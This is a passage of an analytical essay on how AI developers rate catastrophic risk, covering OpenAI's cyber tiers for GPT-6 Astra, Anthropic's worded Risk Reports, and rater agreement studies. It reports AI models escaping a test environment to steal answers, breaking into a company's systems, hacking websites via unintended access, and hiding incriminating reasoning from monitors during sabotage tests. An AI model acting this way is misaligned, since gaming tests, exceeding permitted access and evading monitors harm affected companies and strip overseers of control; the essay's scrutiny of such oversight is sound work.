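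The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study by outside evaluators. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, rather than relying on test scores alone. It then reviews the Safeguards Report and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.

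The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The chief executive or designee also appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. Nobody outside the company has to agree at any step, so the company is rating itself. The US Government Accountability Office would want an independent team for a decision that commits large sums.

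The hardest cases are those in which the tests are inconclusive. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. Testers who fail to get an exploit out of a model may have used the wrong prompts or tools, so OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Some tests are useful only for clearing a model, because a poor score makes the ability unlikely but a good score doesn't prove it.

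This cautious rule is sensible if missing a dangerous ability could lead to deaths and a false alarm would only cause weeks of delay. But a "High" rating may then mean either that the model has the ability or that nobody could show it lacks the ability. Readers need to know which, because more testing might lower the rating in the second case but won't help in the first. OpenAI has also presented the rule as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution", not as a promise to do it every time.

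### GPT-6 Astra

The first model to reach Critical arrived around the time that two other OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, the two models escaped a test environment to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety advocates said these models already seemed to meet the Critical criterion. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree. The criterion requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face included the most severe class, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

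On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra, a model still in development that was not involved in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It placed earlier models, including one of the two involved in the break-in, in the High tier.

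In response to the provisional rating, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of the paused workloads were still on hold on 18 August. The company estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

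Further testing took until the end of the month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three sets of results:

1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
2. The company therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
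3. Experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser it built an attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system it chained several flaws together to turn an ordinary user into one with full control.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, having previously said only that it could not rule this out. The third set of results best supports the new conclusion. Full control of an operating system is close to the kind of evidence Johnson had thought the criterion might require.

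Even so, OpenAI had to use some judgement in matching the evidence to the criterion. The criterion calls for exploits in "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. A strict reader might have wanted evidence from power stations and bank networks. OpenAI based its rating on what the results implied about other targets. That seems right for a warning system, but "many" is vague enough that a rater who wanted a lower rating could easily justify one.

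In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The safeguards had to address both people misusing the model and the model attacking something without authorisation. In misuse tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who kept trying could still get through, so OpenAI also relied on automated filters, account monitoring and restricted access. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities.

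OpenAI built a test for unauthorised action based on the July break-in. It gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Based on tests run after the break-in, OpenAI also believed that the safeguards already on its public products would have stopped it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). One of the company's safeguards is software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *Safety overview* reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of that reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks when testers told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI responded that these were adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety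 restrictions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a less favourable result for Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a software supply chain without authorisation in the institute's simulations. The two organisations used different tests, so both results may be correct. Two days before release, OpenAI described Astra as "our most aligned model to date", but given both results, that description seems to apply only to particular tests.

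### What the rating decided, and what it left open

The Critical rating led OpenAI to tighten isolation, add monitoring, and stop work on Astra until the work met the new rules. OpenAI attributes part of the delay, a two-week pause in training, to the July break-in, but it tied the strictest security level for Astra directly to the possible rating.

Under the 2025 framework, the test for releasing a Critical model is the same as for a High one, which is that the safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk. At Critical, the safeguards have to deal with a greater danger and the requirement also applies during development, but the rating doesn't itself prohibit release. The decisions to release Astra and who could have it were based on the judgement of its safeguards.

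In November, OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting flaws, but only vetted customers could use it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating alone was therefore not enough to predict whether OpenAI would sell a model to everyone or only to selected customers. In September, OpenAI had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, entirely. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Neither requirement is a capability threshold.

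It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused parts of the work but continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after new requirements were in place. If those requirements count as the Critical standard, OpenAI can argue that it resumed only once the standard existed. But it had not halted all the work in the meantime, and it had expected to revise the framework before any model reached this point.

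The timing of the announcement is a weakness. On a single day, OpenAI announced Astra's rating, described the safeguards that a Critical model needs, and reported that Astra had all of them. It published the figures without pass marks, so nobody outside the company could check whether 91.5% was comfortably above the pass mark or whether the pass mark had been set with that result in mind.

A similar dispute arose lower down the scale in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model with a High cyber rating. The framework's safeguards for that rating include protection against a misaligned model (one that works against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. Critics told Fortune that OpenAI had skipped this step. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Each side had some support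 in the framework's table, because the wording OpenAI relied on appears in the column describing the risk but not in the column listing the safeguards.

### The rewrite and the November reviews

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company told reporters it was already rewriting it. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework to codify the new practices as work in progress, and as far as public announcements show, OpenAI had not published the new version by early December 2026. The GPT-6.2 safety report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, uses the existing thresholds. It rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology, and it rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement,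 the first released model to reach that level.

OpenAI has also built a second system alongside the ratings. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It also calls for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, the company had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI training.

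The reviews depend on a project's stage, as do Lavin and colleagues' readiness levels for machine learning, while a rating of High or Critical depends on the model's abilities. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rule that connects the two, such as a stricter review for Critical models, though a reviewer would surely want to know the rating. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company might want both because a model can behave less trustworthily than the last one even if its abilities are no more dangerous.

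### Meta's levels and the European code

Other developers make the judgement differently. Anthropic states some of its conclusions in words such as "very low". Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had three levels (moderate, high and critical), based on how far a model would help someone carry out a specific catastrophe that Meta had described in advance. The framework partly inspired OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

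| Meta's level | Criterion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help towards the catastrophe | Release with suitable safeguards |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to make it possible | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would uniquely make it possible, and safeguards cannot prevent that in the planned use | Stop development |

Meta's critical level takes safeguards into account, and a model rated high must come down to moderate before release. The level therefore decides release, as it did in OpenAI's 2023 version. This makes Meta's rule easier to follow from outside, but whoever assigns the rating must still make the difficult judgment of whether safeguards have brought a model down from high to moderate. The word "uniquely" adds another difficulty, because a model's level could fall when a competitor releases an equally dangerous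 one.

The same rating can also lead to different release decisions at different companies. OpenAI can release a model it rates "High" if the safeguards are good, but Meta's rules bar the release of a model rated "high".

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it. Signatories that make the most capable models must define their own risk tiers, rather than use a common scale, for each of four named risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, though a company may add other measures, such as estimates of probability. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin.

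The Code also requires that each risk have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, the company would have no further threshold to warn it of rising risk. OpenAI's top cyber tier has the same criterion as Critical, and the company has found that Astra meets Critical. Astra has therefore reached every published tier for cyber offence, and OpenAI would need to add a fourth to satisfy the Code. The published document also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is better handled by monitoring after release. That document is a summary, so the full version that regulators see may fill both gaps.

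### Revising the criteria as models approach them

Critics of these policies object that companies rewrite the criteria just as their models approach them, and OpenAI's record lends this some support. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, and by its own account its models were approaching the High threshold for biology that June. It announced the next revision eleven days after it found that Astra might be Critical.

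OpenAI replies that the early criteria were guesses. In the 2023 version, it called its thresholds "speculative" and promised to refine them. When Astra came close to Critical, OpenAI pointed out that it had first published the framework as a planning guide, well before any model had such abilities. This is a fair point about the wording, because no one in 2023 had seen a model find serious flaws in a hardened browser, and criteria written without examples usually need revision once examples exist.

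Comparing the two versions shows which way the changes went.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical for cyberattacks, first route | Exploits across "all software projects" | Exploits in "many" hardened critical systems | Easier to reach |
| Critical for biology | Included helping anyone at all to make a known weapon | That route removed | Harder to reach |
| A model surviving and copying itself unaided | Critical | On a research list, without bands | No longer rated |
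| Persuasion | Four bands | Outside the framework | No longer rated |
| Safeguards needed for release | The safeguarded model tests at Medium or below | OpenAI judges that the safeguards suffice | No fixed mark |

The criticism oversimplifies the changes on cyberattacks. Taken literally, the old wording made the first way to reach Critical almost impossible, since no one could show that a model can break all software. The 2025 wording made it easier to rate Astra Critical. The changes on biology and persuasion were what critics would expect, but that doesn't establish why OpenAI made them.

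The last row matters most for release. A model like Astra would once have needed to score two bands lower with its safeguards on. OpenAI had a good technical reason to abandon that test, but it replaced a fixed, if speculative, threshold with a qualitative standard. The 2025 framework also lets the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

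The company had to change its criteria because it knew too little when it wrote them, but that doesn't explain why it should change them while rating a model against them. OpenAI has accepted some rules for revising its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Safety leaders, the top lawyer and executives are among those who may propose changes, the legal department runs the process, and OpenAI must publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days. This lets outsiders see a revision soon after it happens, but they would learn more if OpenAI also rated each new model under the old criteria for a while, because any difference between the two ratings would then come from the revision and not from the model.

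## What does a worded rating such as "very low risk" tell the reader?

OpenAI kept its named tiers and changed the criteria behind them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a bigger change in February 2026, when it stopped tying future capability thresholds to fixed lists of safeguards and began publishing its judgement of residual risk in words such as "very low".

### From AI Safety Levels to Risk Reports

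Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, originally required the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Each set was called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered less capable models. ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, added filters against weapons questions and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anyone who knew a model's level could look up the safeguards it was supposed to have. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

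Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3 of the policy. The first was that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that a stronger model is available before they finish.

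The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic explains that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which covers the evidence on each threat, the safeguards, and the remaining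 risk. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it.

Critics see this as a retreat. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company should stick to a threshold even when it thinks a crossing "should not count", because a company rushing to release a model will always find a way to rationalise ignoring it. He now expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that one of its models crosses harmlessly. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

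Anthropic has kept adjusting the thresholds since February. In May it narrowed the novel weapons threshold to models that can substitute for scarce human experts, and Mowshowitz worries that this ignores other routes. In July it specified that the threshold for automated AI research is not crossed if the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

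Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its if-then commitments. It had handled unclear cases by applying the stricter safeguards anyway, much as OpenAI did when it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra. That approach works when the next set of safeguards is feasible, as ASL-3 was, but fails when no single company can build them. The practical reason therefore seems to be the strongest of the three. Anthropic adds that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, and that admitting the problem was more honest. The defence is reasonable, but outsiders still have fewer promises to hold the company to.

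### The ratings in February and August 2026

The February ratings below come from the summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The August ratings come from the second report, published on 14 August, as Mowshowitz reports them.

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
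| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Three of the four published ratings therefore rose by one band. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts only two increases and describes automated research as staying at "low", but the February table lists it as "very low". So does *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in which METR, an independent evaluator, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

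Anthropic's wording may have added to the confusion. Just below the February table, the company wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". In the table, "low" is the band above "very low", but in that sentence the word covers both. A reader who remembered only the sentence would conclude in August that nothing had changed.

The misalignment rating also rose without leaving the "very low" band. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In February the company used almost the same words for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than" for earlier models. The qualification shows that the raters thought the risk had grown, but not whether it had grown by a tenth or tenfold.

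### Why the ratings changed

For misalignment, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The underlying argument is more complicated. The August report defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned models would cause after safeguards, and divides it into parts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs the calculation for misalignment that arises by accident in training and leads to harm by one of eight listed routes. For each kind of misalignment, the formula is:

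risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with probability) | Low |

Ratings given in words can't be multiplied. In the first row, with harm measured as a fraction of the worst possible outcome, the product is 0.009 if "high" means 0.9 and "low" means 0.1. If "low" means 0.01 instead, the product is 0.00009, a hundred times smaller. Both readings of "low" are natural, so whoever turns the row into a single rating has to rely on judgement.

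According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that these arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He points out that "very low" was never available, because the total also includes the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned. The same report rates that risk as low, and the total cannot be lower than one of its parts.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without being caught. If that is right, seeing no sabotage is good evidence that there is little of it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic had already missed something large. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed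 old records after the events at OpenAI. This makes it less certain that staff would have noticed if the models were hiding something, though it doesn't prove that they are.

The rating for automated research rose partly because the models improved and partly because the tests stopped being informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products, and that this has made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the company's best task-based tests are saturated, which means models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish between models.

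In CoBench, a newer internal test, models try to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2, an unreleased model, scored 62.8%, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. So the threshold is still some way off, but the evidence for that is weaker than before, as the phrase "with less confidence" at least indicates.

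The rating for known weapons changed because Anthropic found a mistake. Its models with ASL-3 safeguards use classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not screen conversations with contractors who judge the models' answers to help train them. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models in those eleven months. Mowshowitz explains that the classifiers missed these exchanges because they were labeled "internal use".

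The February report therefore appeared while the gap was open, and it listed real-time classifiers first among the protections against this threat. In August, Anthropic revised the February rating from "very low" to "low". Its main concern was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. That seems right, since a mistake that lasted eleven months at this scale suggests that nobody was routinely checking coverage.

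The February raters believed the safeguards they judged were running everywhere. The invented security agent's "Low" residual risk rating would be wrong in the same way if a setting let one customer skip human approval of repairs. A residual risk rating therefore needs evidence that the safeguards are switched on and that they work.

### What is "low", and compared with what?

Anthropic's ratings cover only catastrophic risk, which its policy describes as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For sabotage, the February report's example is a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. An agent that wiped a hospital's records would do serious harm but fall far short of this definition. A rating of "very low risk" in a Risk Report is therefore compatible with frequent ordinary accidents, and a hospital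 manager would be mistaken to read it as a general verdict on safety.

The meaning of a rating also depends on what the risk is compared with. The February report distinguishes absolute risk, which is the level the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices, from marginal risk, which is what Anthropic adds to the risk from everyone else's systems. A company with many equally dangerous competitors could have a low marginal risk even when the absolute risk is high. The policy requires Anthropic to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards.

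Under the policy, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the Risk Report if the absolute risk across the industry is "high" and Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on its own marginal share being small. No equivalent rule applies when a rating moves from "very low" to "low". The company instead weighs risks against benefits, and in February it concluded that its work passed that test. So the worded bands, unlike the older AI Safety Levels, don't have an action fixed in advance for each step.

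The policy also gives no probability or time span for "low" or "very low". Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) says that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the overall ratings are in words. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", so he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". After reading the same arguments about misalignment, he was inclined to say "medium". Without a definition, readers will find it hard to tell whether he disagrees with Anthropic about the danger or only about the word.

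The August report does give numbers for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates the chance that any given capable group tries to make such a weapon, and the chance that an attempt succeeds, at 1% to 10% each. If an attempt succeeds, Anthropic puts the chance that the weapon is used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes.

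The top of that range, about 0.2% a year, is 400 times the bottom. Even an event that unlikely can be a very large risk if it does enough damage. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as harmful as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, and it thinks a novel weapon could be at least ten times worse. A 0.2% chance of something ten times worse has twice the expected damage of a 1% chance of another COVID-19. These figures seem to describe the threat as a whole, so they don't show how much of it Anthropic's models add.

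### How people read words for probability

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI companies did. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped lead the office that produced the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said it meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

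Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take 5. Many colleagues resisted. He called them "poets" and those who wanted numbers "mathematicians". His story is an anecdote about one phrase in one office, but experiments have since found the same problem.

The best-known experiments concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which, unlike Anthropic, officially defines each of its probability terms. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "unlikely" below 33%, and "very unlikely" below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from that report and estimate the probabilities its authors intended. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed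 beside each term.

The volunteers' estimates differed from the official meanings even when the volunteers could look them up. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale, so people read "very likely" as less likely than the panel meant and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the range in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the official meanings. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, and found the same pattern.

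Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) later tested with 924 people how much the position of the numbers affects readers' interpretations of the US intelligence services' probability terms. When the text gave no definitions, 32% of interpretations matched the official ones. When the range stood in brackets after the term, 66% did. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the term, brought no substantial improvement. So a definition in an appendix is probably not enough, and even with the range beside the term, about a third of interpretations differed from the official ones.

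These results apply only partly to AI ratings. The participants were mostly members of the public reading isolated sentences, whereas an executive can ask the rater what a word means. But "very low risk" is harder to interpret than "very unlikely" because it covers severity as well as probability, and the reader has to guess at both. The usual scales are also too coarse for catastrophes. Kent's lowest band above impossibility runs from 2% to 12%, and few people would call a 2% chance of a global disaster a "very low" risk.

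If readers treat "very low" as the volunteers treated "very unlikely", the vague wording will tend to make them overestimate the danger. But an executive who wants to release a product may well read it differently from a volunteer with nothing at stake.

### Are numbers better?

The argument for numbers is that they let people find out where they disagree. Anthropic published an estimate of 5% to 20% per decade that someone would use a novel weapon, so Mowshowitz could argue that this was far too low, given the history of accidents. Nobody can dispute "low" as precisely. Numbers also let others check a rater. If a team gives each of forty releases a 5% chance of a serious incident, about two should have one, and ten incidents would be strong evidence that the team is too optimistic. If the team had called all forty "low risk" instead, it could say that ten was roughly what it had meant.

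Opponents reply that a number without data behind it misleads. The climate panel has long records and physical models, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from. Each of the three factors in Anthropic's weapons estimate is an expert guess, and multiplying them produces a figure that looks more scientific than any of them. Mowshowitz himself makes a version of this objection. He thinks a result of 0.2% a year should arouse suspicion when the model behind it is so uncertain. Checking ratings against outcomes doesn't help much either, because a rating of a once-in-a-century disaster could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades without anyone finding out.

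This objection works well against a single figure such as 0.2%, but less well against a range. Raters who write "low" already have some range in mind, as Kent's colleagues did, and leaving it out doesn't make their guess any better founded. A range as wide as 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 is hardly precise, and readers can see from its width how little anyone knows. If raters can't give even a wide range, the executive should know that before reading the word "low".

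The case for numbers is stronger for more ordinary harms, because data on them soon accumulate. The team behind the security agent could write that the residual risk is low, meaning the agent has between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 20 chance of damaging a customer's data in its first year, based on two days of tests by the team's own staff. That would take one more line than "Low" and would let the executive ask whether 1 in 20 is acceptable and how another month of testing would change the range.

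## Do different raters reach the same rating?

Two raters can agree on what "low" means and still put the same system in different bands because they read the evidence or the criteria differently. If that happens often, the rating an executive sees depends partly on who gave it. Researchers have closely measured how much raters agree (inter-rater reliability) on software security flaws, but have hardly measured it for AI risk tiers.

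### How to measure agreement

Suppose the maker of the invented security agent asks two reviewers to rate the same 100 past releases separately, giving each release a Low, Medium or High risk rating.

| First reviewer | Second says Low | Second says Medium | Second says High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| Medium | 12 | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

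The simplest measure is percentage agreement. The reviewers chose the same band for 45 + 12 + 13 releases, which is 70%. But some of those matches would happen by chance. The first reviewer chooses Low 50% of the time and the second 60%, so if they assigned labels at random at their usual rates, both would choose Low for 30% of the releases. They would both choose Medium for 6% and High for 4%, for a total chance agreement of 40%.

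Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

The reviewers got halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every case belongs in one band. Suppose two reviewers each rate five of 100 releases High and the rest Low, but only one release is rated High by both. They agree on 92% of the releases, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. A company whose products are mostly harmless could report high percentage agreement even though its reviewers rarely agree on which ones are dangerous.

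Plain kappa counts a disagreement between Low and High the same as one between Low and Medium. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. In the common squared version, a disagreement of one band counts as 1 point, two bands as 4 and three bands as 9. The table has 26 disagreements of one band and four of two bands, for a total of 42 points, compared with 126 expected by chance. Weighted kappa is 1 − 42/126, or 0.67. It is higher than plain kappa because most of the disagreements were small. The squared penalties also assume that the bands are evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

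None of these measures shows whether the raters are right, because two reviewers who trust the same faulty test can agree and both be wrong.

### Security experts who disagree with each other and with themselves

Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to help decide which software flaws to repair first. A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score falls into one of five bands: None (0), Low (up to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 and above). According to the official specification, the result should not depend on who does the rating.

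Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 people who were using CVSS at the time. They averaged 6.5 years of experience with it, and half considered themselves advanced or expert. The researchers chose eight real flaws and gave each participant written descriptions of four. They focused on three of the eight questions, which experienced users had told them often cause arguments.

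| Question | Flaw | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over a network, or locally? | Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local |
| Same question | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network |
| Does the victim have to do anything? | Attacker's code runs when the victim clicks a link | 76% yes |
| Same question | Attacker's code sits in a web page the victim visits | 58% yes |
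| Can the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes for each |

The last question, called Scope, did worst. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

A disagreement over one question doesn't always change the band. With the official answers, the Chrome flaw scores 8.8, which is High. A rater who answers "local" instead of "network" gets 7.8, also High. But about 40% of participants thought the harm could spread, and that answer raises the score to 9.6, which is Critical. The effect of a vague criterion therefore depends on how close the case is to a boundary.

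Overall severity bands varied most for a missing setting that helps protect login cookies. Some participants argued that this was not a vulnerability, since an attacker needs another flaw to exploit it, and 7.1% rated it None. Wunder and colleagues also cite a study of an older version of CVSS, by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of participants' ratings differed in severity from those in the main US vulnerability database.

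Raters can also agree on the wrong rating for a flaw because they share the same mistake. When Wunder and colleagues asked participants what the question about "availability" covers, 57% included the availability of data, which the official guide excludes. Only 38% gave the right answer.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them.

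| Flaw | People | Same band | Lower band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a web page | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie protection | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of these 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different band. Each person gave two repeat ratings, and 68% of people changed at least one. Ratings went up about as often as down, so the changes look more like noise than a general shift in opinion. Raters who are inconsistent in their own ratings are also less likely to agree with each other.

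Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, although an earlier experiment had found that experience improved accuracy. Those who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Together, the personal factors that Wunder and colleagues examined explained only 12% of the differences in accuracy, so they blamed the questions more than the participants.

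Some raters also picked the band first and then chose answers to produce it. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily because it forced the score down to Low, which seemed the right band. A formula can't make ratings consistent if people use it this way.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement in daily use. The researchers picked contentious questions, and the participants worked alone from short descriptions. At work, an average of about ten people take part in each evaluation, and colleagues often check the result. AI release ratings also get far more time. The median CVSS rating takes five minutes, whereas OpenAI spent more than three weeks deciding GPT-6 Astra's rating. But the questions in CVSS are narrower than whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems, and its official guide has 29 worked examples. More time won't necessarily produce agreement between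 raters who use different definitions.

### Disagreement over readiness levels

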